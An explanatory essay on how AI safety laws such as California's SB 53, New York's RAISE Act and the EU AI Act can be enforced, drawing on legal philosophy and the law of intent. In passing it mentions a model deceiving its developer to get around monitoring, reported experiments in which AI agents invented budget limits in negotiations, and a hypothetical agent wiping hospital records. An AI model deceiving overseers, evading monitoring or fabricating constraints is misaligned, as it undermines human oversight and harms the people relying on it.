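# Enforcing AI safety requirements through law: the limits of proof and administration

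## How a legal duty is enforced, and what AI safety laws now demand

AI safety law is the set of statutes and regulations that oblige the companies training the most capable AI models to guard against severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control. Legislatures have written nearly all of it since 2024. They can write any duty into such a law, including a duty to be careful, honest or well-intentioned, but a duty is enforceable only if an official can notice that a company fell short, prove it, and impose a consequence that the company wants to avoid. The practical question is which of the things the public wants AI developers to do a regulator can make them do.

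### The laws as of December 2026

California was the first US state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that there are five to eight such companies. These companies must publish a safety framework (a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk), follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

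New York came next with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten one on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The rewritten version copies most of California's text but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and creates a supervising office inside the state's Department of Financial Services.

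Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is the newest of the three state laws. The state House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). All three states worked from one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent outsider. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only California's law is in effect so far.

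The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers far more than frontier models. It sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this status once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the California figure. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine providers who breach them to start on 2 August 2026.

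The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement, not a law. President Trump signed the one-page text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September 2026 and called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their tools from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In December they accepted deadlines of 31 December 2026 for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define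 the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord also gives officials no grounds to sue a company that misses a deadline.

### From the wording of a duty to a penalty

Enforcement of an actual law runs in a fixed order, and a case can die at any point along the way.

The legislature first has to define who owes the duty and what counts as a breach. If a statute told developers to release only "safe" models, a company and a regulator could both read it honestly and still disagree about which models qualify. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by using training compute, which is observable, as a proxy for danger. But someone still has to check the compute totals, which are in the developer's own logs. California's legislators anticipated this difficulty. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the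 definitions every year, with a preference for ones that people other than the developer can verify.

Next, somebody has to detect the breach. A developer might skip a promised test on a model it uses only internally, and no outsider would know the model existed.

The regulator then has to find evidence to support its suspicion. Suppose a former employee tells the regulator about the skipped test. The regulator asks for the messages in which managers decided to skip it, and learns that the company's chat system deletes everything after thirty days. The state laws address only a small part of this problem. California and New York require a developer that redacts part of a published safety document to keep the redacted material for five years, but that requirement doesn't cover the chat messages.

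Once the authority has gathered evidence, it has to prove each part of the breach. Under a law against releasing a model known to be dangerous, it might show that the model helped an intruder break into a hospital network and that an engineer had warned of this risk. It could still lose if it has no evidence that the warning reached the person who approved the release.

The last step in enforcement is the remedy, which can also fail. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, thousands of people have copies and no court order will get them back. A fine can be too small to matter to a large company. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, while OpenAI was reportedly raising funds in September 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to Basu.

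Enforcement of a duty can fail most of the time even when each step usually works. If each of the five steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the authority would complete all five in about one breach out of three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Nobody has measured the real rates for AI, and the steps surely aren't independent.

### Elements, burdens and standards of proof

Lawyers split a breach into elements, the separate facts that a claimant must prove. New York's duty to report incidents is a good specimen. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has seventy-two hours to report a "critical safety incident". To win a penalty, the state's Attorney General would have to prove that:

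- the defendant is a large frontier developer;
- an incident within the statutory definition took place;
- the company determined that it had, or learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that it had;
- seventy-two hours then passed without a report.

Revenue figures and training records establish whether the company is large enough, and the state office knows whether it received a report. Proving that an incident occurred is harder. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Expert witnesses could argue at length over that phrase. The words "reasonable belief" help the state somewhat, because it need only show that people at the company had facts from which a reasonable person would have drawn the right conclusion, even if no one there did. But the state must prove all four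 elements to win the case.

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It normally rests on the accuser, so a developer with sparse records starts with an advantage.

The standard of proof depends on the kind of case. In civil cases, including most suits for civil penalties, it is usually the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. The claimant must persuade the court, on all the evidence, that a fact is more likely true than false, which means a probability above 0.5. Criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts mostly refuse to put a number on that, though commentators who do tend to set it above 0.9. If the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that a company's head of safety knew about a defect, that is enough to prove knowledge in a civil case but not in a criminal one.

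American law also has a middle standard, "clear and convincing evidence", and the clause of SB 53 that protects employees who report dangers uses both this standard and the preponderance. An employee dismissed after making such a report must prove, by a preponderance, that unlawful retaliation contributed to the dismissal. If she does, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If the court finds the developer's claim only 60 percent likely to be true, the developer loses. SB 53 sets no special standard for the Attorney General's penalty suits, so California's ordinary civil standard applies.

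### Before or after harm, by a regulator or a victim

A driver can be fined for speeding without causing a crash. Much of AI safety law works the same way. Failing to produce a required plan or report is itself the breach, so the authority can act before anyone is hurt. But this means the authority has no injury to use as evidence. If the duty concerns danger itself, the authority has to prove in court that harm could have occurred, even though none did.

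When the law acts after harm instead, the damage is plain, and the dispute is over who caused it and whether they were at fault. This works tolerably well for ordinary accidents but badly for the events these statutes address. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Enforcement that begins only after harm would come after those losses had occurred, and the company might not have the money to pay for them.

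*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls the lawmakers' version of this an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers may entrench policies that don't work if they respond early, or leave society exposed if they wait. The paper describes SB 53 as partly a way out, because the disclosures the law requires give later lawmakers evidence to work from.

Enforcement also depends on who brings the case. A regulator or attorney general sues on behalf of the public and, where the statute allows, needs no victim. But these officials choose their cases with limited staff and under political pressure. Private claimants sue over their own injury, must connect it to the defendant's conduct, and keep the compensation. Private suits can go ahead when officials would rather not act, and they let the claimant's lawyers demand internal documents.

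The three state laws rely almost entirely on officials for enforcement. Only California's Attorney General can recover SB 53's penalties, and neither New York nor Illinois created a private right to sue. If an attorney general doesn't bring a case, the developer's duty to publish or report goes unenforced in that state. But employees who suffer retaliation in California can sue, and older claims such as negligence remain available because the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act add to existing law without replacing it.

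### Limits of evidence and limits of administration

Two different things stop a duty from working, and people often run them together.

An evidentiary limit is a limit on what an authority can prove with the evidence it can get. For example, a law might prohibit a company from releasing a model it knows can evade human oversight. If every executive testifies that they didn't know, and no email or other evidence contradicts them, the prosecution will fail even if the prosecutor is sure they are lying.

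An administrability limit comes from the money, skill, time and consistency that a duty requires of officials and courts. For example, a state office might have to decide whether each developer took "reasonable care" with each release. Even if the developers handed over all the evidence it needs, the office could have only five people able to read it, a new model could arrive every few weeks, and two reviewers could reach different answers from the same file.

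More staff would greatly help that office but not the prosecutor, who needs the legislature to change either what the law requires her to prove or who has to prove it. In practice, the limits of proof and administration can both affect the same duty. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. An agency without that expertise struggles to know which records to request and to judge the ones it receives.

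### Seven types of duty

The duties in these laws, and in proposals for stricter ones, fall into seven types according to what an official would have to prove. The types run roughly from easy to hard to prove.

1. Filing or publishing a document. The official shows that the document is missing or incomplete. In New York, a large developer without a current disclosure statement on file will face a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing.
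2. Telling the truth. The official shows what the company said, that it was false or misleading, and that the falsehood mattered. California and New York both exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the company's honesty can become part of the dispute. This duty might even give the White House accord some indirect force: a developer that lied about its accord controls could be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids.
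3. Following one's own plan. The official lays the company's safety framework beside its conduct and looks for a mismatch. A framework that promises to "consider appropriate testing" is very hard to violate.
4. Reporting incidents. The official proves the event, what the company had learned about it, and the time that passed.
5. Carrying out tests. Whether a test took place is a matter of record. Whether it was any good is a matter for experts. The EU requires model evaluations directly, while in the three states a duty to test arises mainly through the company's own framework.
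6. Keeping risk acceptably low. The official has to establish how large a risk was and where the acceptable level lies, often with no accident to learn from. The EU duty to mitigate systemic risk is of this type.
7. Not acting with a forbidden state of mind. The official proves what somebody intended, knew or chose to ignore. California's ban on retaliation comes close. A company may fire an engineer, but it may not fire her because she warned the Attorney General, and so the case turns on the company's reasons.

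One provision can belong to several types. The order is approximate, since a plain lie in a published report may be easier to prove than a late incident report.

The three state laws mostly impose duties of the first four types. John Bailey defends that choice in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. That seems fair, but the duties whose breach is easiest to prove tend to have the least to do with safety. SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish the languages each new model supports, which an official could check in a minute.

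New York's legislature tried to go further with the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, which would have barred the release of models posing certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it at the time. Hochul signed the bill but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She was objecting to the bill as a whole, so the ban on risky releases was probably not the only cause. The legislature then repealed the text before it took effect, and the replacement contains no such ban.

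## Which moral norms are fit to become law

New York's legislature dropped its ban on risky releases, but hardly anyone thinks it is fine to release a dangerous model. Since the eighteenth century, legal philosophers have tried to explain how a sound and even important moral norm can still make a bad law.

Which moral norms are fit to become law is a different question from whether the law may enforce morality at all, which is the more famous one. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. A century later, the British judge Patrick Devlin replied that a shared morality holds a society together, so the state may legislate against immorality as such. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended a modified version of Mill's principle against him. AI safety norms pass on either view, because they concern harm to others. Wall (2023),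 in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on enforcing morality, separates principled limits on enforcement from pragmatic reasons for limiting it, and only the pragmatic reasons are at issue here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, Devlin thought immorality gave the state a reason to legislate, but that "factors of expediency" could defeat this reason. Michael Moore, a present-day ally of Devlin's, sees some reason to criminalise even treachery among friends, but thinks practical obstacles rule it out.

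### When punishing costs more than it prevents

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of English utilitarianism, started from the premise that all punishment is an evil, which only the prevention of a greater evil can justify. In *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he listed four situations in which it fails that test:

- Punishment is groundless if the act does no harm on the whole, for example because the person affected freely consented.
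- It is inefficacious if the threat can't prevent the act. Bentham's examples include retroactive laws, laws nobody has heard of, and people who don't know the facts that make their act harmful.
- It is unprofitable if it does more harm than it prevents.
- It is needless if something cheaper, such as instruction, would work as well.

Bentham thought that most of the gap between morals and law came from cases where punishment would be "unprofitable", meaning that it would do more harm than it prevented. In *Of the Limits of the Penal Branch of Jurisprudence*, he wrote that many of these cases arise because offenders are hard to detect. If offenders expect to get away with an act, the legislature has to make the punishment harsher to make up for the low chance of being punished, and Bentham admitted that the size of the increase "can be but guess-work".

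Suppose a company gains *g* by breaking a duty, the authority detects and proves the breach with probability *p*, and the fine is *F*. A company that cares only about money will comply if *pF* is greater than *g*, so the fine has to exceed *g*/*p*. If a developer saves $20 million by skipping a set of tests, and the authority has a 5 percent chance of detecting and proving the breach, the fine would have to exceed $400 million. Even if the developer were certain to pay SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, skipping the tests would leave it $19 million ahead, unless the damage to its reputation made up the difference.

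Bentham also worried about punishing the innocent. If a legislature can't define the guilty act precisely, judges will apply the definition to people who did nothing wrong. He thought this was why most legislators had left rudeness, treachery and ingratitude alone. In a hypothetical example, developers release a hundred models, and in ten cases the company hid serious doubts about safety. An agency examines all hundred and judges each case correctly 80 percent of the time. It will catch eight of the ten guilty companies, but it will also condemn eighteen of the ninety innocent ones, so more than two thirds of its penalties will be mistakes. The mistakes also weaken deterrence. If honest companies face a 20 percent chance of a fine and dishonest ones an 80 percent chance, honesty lowers a company's chance of a fine by only 60 percentage points, so a $100 million fine deters about as much as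 a $60 million fine imposed without error.

Searching for evidence can also do harm. Bentham wrote that officials would have to spread dismay through every family to prosecute drunkenness and fornication. In a fairly close parallel, if investigators could read every engineer's private messages at an AI company for signs of doubt, engineers would stop writing their doubts down, and the company would lose a source of warnings.

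Bentham still thought that, of all moral rules, those against injuring other people most needed the legislature's help. AI safety duties are mostly rules of this kind.

Conscience and reputation are cheaper alternatives to law. Shavell (2001), in *Law versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct*, compares them with law on their cost to society, the size and likelihood of their sanctions, and the information they need. Law works mainly through the threat of sanctions, while morality works through guilt, other people's disapproval, praise, and the pleasure of having behaved well. Guilt is a likely sanction because someone who lies to an inspector always knows it. But its strength is limited, and a large enough gain will outweigh it for many people. Guilt is also weaker in companies, which have no conscience apart from those of their staff. If two hundred people each contribute a little to a reckless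 release, perhaps none of them will feel responsible.

### Motives and outward acts

Immanuel Kant had a different reason for keeping some duties out of the law. In *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals*, he divides duties into those that a legislature can impose from outside and those that concern a person's own purposes. A legislature can't impose a purpose, he argued, because adopting one is an act of the mind that no outside force can perform for somebody. It can command outward acts that tend to encourage the purpose. His example in *The Science of Right* is a debt. A creditor's right to repayment lets him compel the debtor to pay, but it doesn't include a right to make the debtor feel that he ought to.

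On this view, a government can make a company test its model, but it can't make the executives care about the result. Better evidence wouldn't change this, because executives who openly admitted their indifference would still be indifferent after paying a fine.

Kant's point is consistent with laws that mention intent. A law against lying to inspectors prohibits an outward act, making a false statement, when someone does it with a certain state of mind, whereas a law requiring "sincere concern for safety" would demand the state of mind itself. Legislatures often pass laws of the first kind, and the difficulty with them is proving intent.

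The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes went further in *Torts—Trespass and Negligence*, a lecture he published in 1881, and argued that even the law of fault mostly ignores what went on in the defendant's head. He wrote that "a man may have as bad a heart as he chooses", provided that he acts within the rules. He also imagined a defendant who testifies that he thought carefully about what a prudent man would do and then did it. The judge would tell the jury to disregard the defendant's opinion of his own prudence and decide whether the conduct was prudent. Courts also make no allowance for a man who was born hasty and awkward.

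Holmes gave two reasons for holding everyone to the same legal standard. The first is that courts can't measure each person's powers and limitations. The second, which he thought the better explanation, is that people who live together need everyone to meet a certain average of conduct, since a clumsy neighbour does as much damage as a careless one. The second reason would hold even if courts could make those measurements. It also applies easily to AI developers, since people harmed by a model are no better off if its developer did its best.

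In *The Common Law*, which contains the lecture, Holmes accepted that some crimes are exceptions and require actual intent. He explained most of them by the danger the intent reveals. An act that looks innocent becomes worth punishing if the person means to follow it with a harmful one.

### Whether anyone can state the norm

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that much of morality has the wrong form for law. His book *The Morality of Law* (1964) distinguishes a morality of duty, which contains the basic rules a society can't do without, from a morality of aspiration, which concerns excellence. Fuller borrowed a comparison from Adam Smith, in which duties are like the rules of grammar and aspirations are like a critic's advice on writing beautifully. An examiner would find it harder to penalize dull prose than a grammatical error.

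Fuller also set out what a legal system needs in order to guide anyone at all. He told the story of an inept king, Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, which *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists. Rex may:

1. make no general rules, and decide each case as it comes;
2. keep the rules from the people who must follow them;
3. legislate retroactively;
4. write rules that nobody can understand;
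5. write rules that contradict each other;
6. demand the impossible;
7. change the rules so often that nobody can plan around them;
8. announce one set of rules and administer another.

AI law could fail in several of these ways. A duty to guarantee that a model will never cause harm would demand the impossible. Frequent changes are harder to avoid, because definitions will go out of date as the technology changes, but revising them every few months gives companies no time to plan. A statute might also require "reasonable care" while officials, short of time, check only that each company has sent in its form. That would be Rex's eighth failure, and it would be hard for outsiders to detect.

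Kant saw a similar problem with vague claims. In a partnership that shares profits equally, one partner may have done more work than the others and lost more as a result. Fairness entitles him to a larger share, but the contract gives a judge no way to calculate how much larger. Kant concluded that such a claim belongs in a "court of conscience".

Holmes was more optimistic, because he thought courts could start with a vague norm and make it precise over time. A law of King Alfred's dealt with a man who impaled himself on a spear that someone else was carrying. The carrier was liable if the point was three fingers higher than the butt, but not if the spear was level. Traffic law replaced a general test of carelessness with a rule about which side of the road to drive on. But this process needs a steady supply of cases, and the ones about spears and carriages came from centuries of ordinary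 accidents. SB 53's main duties apply to five to eight companies, and catastrophes will hopefully be very rare, so courts could wait a long time for enough cases to establish what a careful developer does.

### Six tests

These accounts suggest six questions to ask about any moral norm before turning it into law:

1. Can the legislature state it in advance, clearly enough for a company to know what to do?
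2. Can someone outside the company observe a breach?
3. Would different officials, given the same facts, reach the same answer?
4. Can an authority prove a breach without too many errors, counting both the guilty it misses and the innocent it condemns?
5. Does enforcement cost less than the harm it prevents?
6. Do conscience and reputation fall short on their own, so that a law would add something?

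A norm can do badly on one question and still be worth enacting, because the fifth question is a comparison. If a breach could kill thousands of people, a legislature should accept more expense and more mistakes than it would for a parking offence. But higher stakes don't make a breach easier to prove, and an authority that never wins a case will deter very little.

### The argument for leaving some norms out

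The case against legislating certain safety norms runs as follows:

1. A legislature should enact a norm only if officials can establish breaches at tolerable cost and with tolerable error.
2. Whether somebody has breached certain safety norms depends on sincerity, motive or judgement.
3. Officials can't establish those things at tolerable cost and with tolerable error.
4. So the legislature should leave these norms to morality or replace them with proxies that officials can check.

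Premise 1 is reasonable if "tolerable" depends on the stakes. Premise 2 wrongly groups judgements with motives. An expert with the same file can review a developer's judgement and say whether it was sensible, which is how Holmes's "prudent man" standard works. Nobody can review a motive that way, because the same act may be right or wrong depending on why the person did it.

Premise 3 is the weakest, at least as a general claim, because courts regularly decide questions of motive in fraud and discrimination cases. Whether they could do so for a particular AI safety norm depends on what records exist and who is willing to talk. The conclusion also omits the option of a legislature keeping the norm and putting the burden of proof on the company, as SB 53 partly does for employees who suffer retaliation. So although the argument is a good reason to be suspicious of a proposed duty, it is a poor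 reason to reject a whole class of duties without examining each one.

### Four safety norms

The norm "do not mislead the people who oversee you" is well suited to become law. A legislature can state it, the company's statement is on record, and an official can compare that statement with the test results. Enforcement is harder when each sentence is true but the overall impression is false. For example, a developer might describe nine reassuring evaluations at length and mention the alarming tenth in an appendix. A legislature could address much of this problem by requiring companies to submit all their results in a fixed format, which would leave less room for misleading emphasis.

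The norm "do not release a model you doubt is safe" is hard to fault morally but would make a very bad statute. Every competent engineer has some doubts about every frontier model. If any doubt counted, no company could release anything, and if only serious doubts counted, two officials reading the same emails could easily disagree about which doubts were serious. The law would also reward developers for not looking for problems, since those who look hard will have doubts and those who don't look will have none. It would be better to follow Holmes and ask whether a prudent developer would have doubted the model's safety, whatever the actual developer thought. A simpler substitute would be to require certain tests before release and prohibit release if the model fails them.

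A rule against cutting safety work to win a race would be hard to enforce because a violation depends entirely on motive. A company might cancel a safety project because a rival is about to launch or because the project wasn't working, and its budget would look the same either way. Employment law handles similar questions about motive, but a dismissed engineer knows she has lost her job and has every reason to complain, while a cancelled project has no obvious victim. The law could instead require a minimum interval between the end of testing and release, or a written explanation of any departure from the published safety framework. A minimum safety budget would be easier to evade, since a company can relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

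This norm also has a strong need for legal support, because companies are under the most pressure to ignore their conscience when they are racing each other. Kant discussed a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself. No criminal penalty could deter him, Kant argued, because the threat of an uncertain death sentence can't outweigh certain death by drowning. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it launches second faces a milder version of this problem. A binding rule could help the more scrupulous companies, which would no longer lose ground by behaving well. The norm therefore has one of the stronger claims to legal backing, although it is also among the hardest to write down.

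*Take unlikely catastrophes seriously* is an aspiration in Fuller's sense. It doesn't specify an act, and a company could produce a fifty-page analysis of engineered pandemics without anyone in charge thinking about the subject. A legislature can at most do what Kant suggested and require outward acts that make the attitude more likely, such as a written assessment of named scenarios signed by a senior executive. The safety frameworks that the state laws require already do some of this. Some executives will learn something from these assessments, but the requirement won't stop others from delegating the work.

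### Objections

Most of these answers replace a moral norm with a proxy, and a proxy can fail to serve the norm's purpose. Holmes, in *The Path of the Law*, advised anyone who wants to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the material consequences. If certain duties begin at 10²⁶ training operations, the bad man will avoid them by training a dangerous model with slightly fewer. Leslie Green, in a *New York University Law Review* article on Hart and Fuller, argues that law has vices of its own, including legalism, roughly an excessive attachment to rules at the expense of their purpose.

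This is a serious drawback, and no drafting will remove it entirely, but some proxies are much harder to game than others. A company can satisfy a duty to "describe its approach" to a risk by writing a paragraph, without changing anything it does, but it would find it much harder to fake the results of a test that an outsider chooses and runs. It is therefore useful for a legislature to ask how much it would cost a company to satisfy a proxy without making its model any safer.

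Seana Shiffrin makes almost the opposite complaint in *Inducing Moral Deliberation: On the Occasional Virtues of Fog* (2010). She argues that clarity can be a drawback, since a precise rule lets people comply without thinking. A vague standard such as "good faith" makes them ask what they owe to others. If she is right, the first of the six tests excludes some norms because of the vagueness that makes them valuable.

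Her argument for vague duties may apply better to frontier AI than to most industries. There are few companies, they employ people who already think about these questions, and the technology changes too quickly for any list of precautions to stay complete. However, a large company tends to respond to a vague duty by asking its lawyers how exposed it is, which they can answer without any moral reflection. A vague duty also has the least effect on companies that expect no one to prove a breach. One compromise is to keep the vague duty and add a modest, checkable one, such as writing down the reasons for a release decision before making it.

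Mark Greenberg and Scott Hershovitz challenge the six tests' assumption that moral norms are already complete when the legislature picks some to enforce. In *The Moral Impact Theory of Law* (2014), Greenberg argues that a legal obligation is a moral obligation that legal institutions have created by their actions. In *The End of Jurisprudence* (2015), Hershovitz defends the related view that legal practice is a way of changing what people morally owe each other. For example, nobody has a natural duty to drive on the left, but once a legislature has chosen the left, driving on the right is reckless and wrong. Similarly, until New York set a seventy-two-hour deadline, no developer had a moral duty to report an incident within exactly that time.

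If this is correct, it strengthens the case for proxies. A deadline or a compute threshold may start out as an arbitrary line that a decent company later has a moral reason to respect, partly because its competitors do. But this doesn't help an official who can't tell whether a company breached its duty, because a breach is just as hard to prove when a statute created the duty as when the duty already existed.

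A law may also work without enforcement. Rasmusen (2015) notes in *Law, Coercion, and Expression* that nobody believes penalties motivate all compliance, and that they may not even be the typical motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who argues that people obey the law largely because they see it as legitimate. So a statute that told companies to take catastrophic risk seriously might change their behaviour without any prosecutions, by giving worried employees something to cite in meetings.

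The evidence that laws change moral attitudes is unclear. Bilz and Nadler, in *Law, Psychology, and Morality*, discuss city ordinances that require owners to clean up after their dogs. The ordinances may have changed what people thought of as responsible ownership, or cities may have passed them because opinion had already changed. Bilz and Nadler suspect that the influence runs both ways. Neighbours can also see what dog owners do, whereas much of what happens in an AI company is out of public view. If a duty isn't enforced, companies that obey it pay to comply while their rivals don't, and if everyone can see that officials ignore one part of a statute, they may take the rest less seriously. A legislature that mainly wants to declare a value can put it in the statute's statement of purpose, without attaching a fine that no official expects to impose.

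## Proving intent

Criminal lawyers have the most careful vocabulary for states of mind, and the drafters of AI laws borrow from it. Many American states took their definitions from the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute by the American Law Institute that sorts guilty states of mind into four levels. Suppose an AI company releases an agent that does office work, and the agent wipes a hospital's patient records. A single executive approved the release. Under the Code, she acted:

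- purposely, if wiping the records was her "conscious object", perhaps because the hospital was suing her company;
- knowingly, if she only wanted a successful launch but was aware that the loss was "practically certain", because the agent had wiped the records in every trial;
- recklessly, if the agent had wiped them in one trial out of twenty, and she read that result and approved the release anyway without a good reason;
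- negligently, if nobody ran a trial and the danger never crossed her mind, though it should have.

Recklessness means ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and criminal negligence means failing to notice one. Either must be a "gross deviation" from proper conduct, so criminal negligence requires more than the ordinary carelessness that makes someone liable for damages.

The executive's outward act and the damage are the same in all four cases, but the mental state a statute requires can decide whether a prosecutor can win. To prove purpose, the prosecutor has to show what the executive wanted. To prove recklessness, he has to show that she was aware of the risk. To prove negligence, he needs very little evidence about her mind, because the law compares her with a reasonable person, much like Holmes's prudent man. Proof of a higher level also satisfies a statute that requires a lower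 one, and where a criminal statute specifies no level, the Code requires at least recklessness.

### Inferring intent

Nobody can observe an intention, so courts infer it from circumstances. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes a common inference that a person who keeps adjusting her methods until she gets a result probably wanted that result, since people who cause harm by accident don't usually work around the obstacles to it. If an executive saw an AI agent do badly in a test and then ordered her staff to demonstrate it only on empty databases, a jury could infer that she knew about the problem. A product's design can be evidence too, as with the Volkswagen software that recognised an emissions test.

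Internal documents can provide more direct evidence of intent. A message that acknowledged a release would harm hospitals and approved it anyway would nearly prove intent, but most messages are less clear. An engineer who writes "this thing is going to eat somebody's database" may be giving a warning or making a joke, and the executive who approved the release may not have read it.

Motive is usually the weakest of these kinds of evidence. The executive's bonus may have depended on the launch date, but a jury can infer almost nothing about her intent from that if nine in ten honest executives have similar bonuses.

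### The company, the employee and the model

People arguing about an AI accident often run together what an employee intended, what the company intended, and whether the model can intend anything.

The evidence above concerns the ordinary case, an individual employee's intent. A company has no mind, so courts attribute its agents' intent to it. Gervais and Nay call this an explicit legal fiction and trace it to *New York Central* (1909), in which the US Supreme Court allowed a company to be convicted based on its agent's intent. Under the federal rule, an employee's intent counts as the company's if she was doing her job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit. An engineer who secretly switches off a monitor to meet a deadline can therefore make the company guilty even if its directors would have stopped him. Some states convict a company only if someone senior took part in the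 crime or tolerated it.

Requiring proof of intent works badly when many people share a decision. One employee may know that an AI agent sometimes deletes files, another may know that a hospital has bought it, and a third may sign the release form knowing neither. Courts have sometimes combined what several employees knew, but combining their purposes is harder. If none of the three wanted the hospital's records deleted, there is no such purpose to attribute to the company.

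A model can't intend anything in the sense that matters for guilt, because the law imposes its duties on persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling AI systems to follow the law, as it currently stands, to telling cows to follow it. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes changing this by making AI agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily rights. Companies are a poor precedent for treating models as offenders. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that nonhuman legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to the Hindu idol, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace.

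### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ayres and Balkin worry that if liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by replacing an employee with a program. They propose two remedies, both already used in other areas of law, that would make a person or company pay. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it could ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

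Ayres and Balkin use defamation as one of their two worked examples. An American public figure who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a senator, asking what the chatbot knew makes no sense. Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot as a defectively designed product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering outputs and testing.

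Gervais and Nay object that this concedes too much. They argue that legal intent has never been a description of anyone's inner life, and that AI agents now behave in ways that lead courts to infer purpose in people. In one experiment, they gave an agent a programming task and sabotaged its environment in fifty trials. The agent changed methods repeatedly but never switched to a different goal. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents also made up budget limits that weren't in their instructions.

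This disagreement about machine intent matters little. Gervais and Nay also refuse to attribute guilt to the model, since nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it, and they look instead at whether the people who deployed it were reckless. Ayres and Balkin already allow courts to ascribe intentions. The experiments are more useful as evidence of what a deployer should have expected than of a machine's guilty mind.

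A different objection seems stronger. Ayres and Balkin accept that the law often demands proof of a person's actual state of mind to protect liberty, because people who fear a mistaken verdict avoid innocent acts as well as guilty ones. They say this doesn't apply to programs, which don't fear being sued. But developers do, and under the proposal a developer could be liable for unreasonable design where a human wrongdoer would be liable only for acting knowingly or on purpose. That is tolerable when the consequence is damages or a fine, which a company can treat as a cost of business, but sending an engineer to prison on the same basis would be much harder to defend. Ayres and Balkin's two worked examples, defamation and copyright, concern civil liability, where their proposal is most convincing.

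Companies may also argue that nobody could have foreseen the unusual way an agent caused harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that excusing developers because the exact causal pathway was novel misplaces responsibility. A 2025 California bill, AB 316, bars defendants from making the related argument that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025).

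### Conduct that would be a crime "if committed by a human"

SB 53 avoids the question of machine intent by comparing a model's conduct to a human's. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the text published by AGORA, includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This clause determines which dangers a developer's safety framework must cover and which disasters the developer must report, but nobody is prosecuted for theft under it.

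O'Keefe calls this the "Fictive Approach" and sees some merit in it. Legislators don't have to invent a new kind of legal subject, and lawyers already reason this way about people who are immune from prosecution, such as the King of England.

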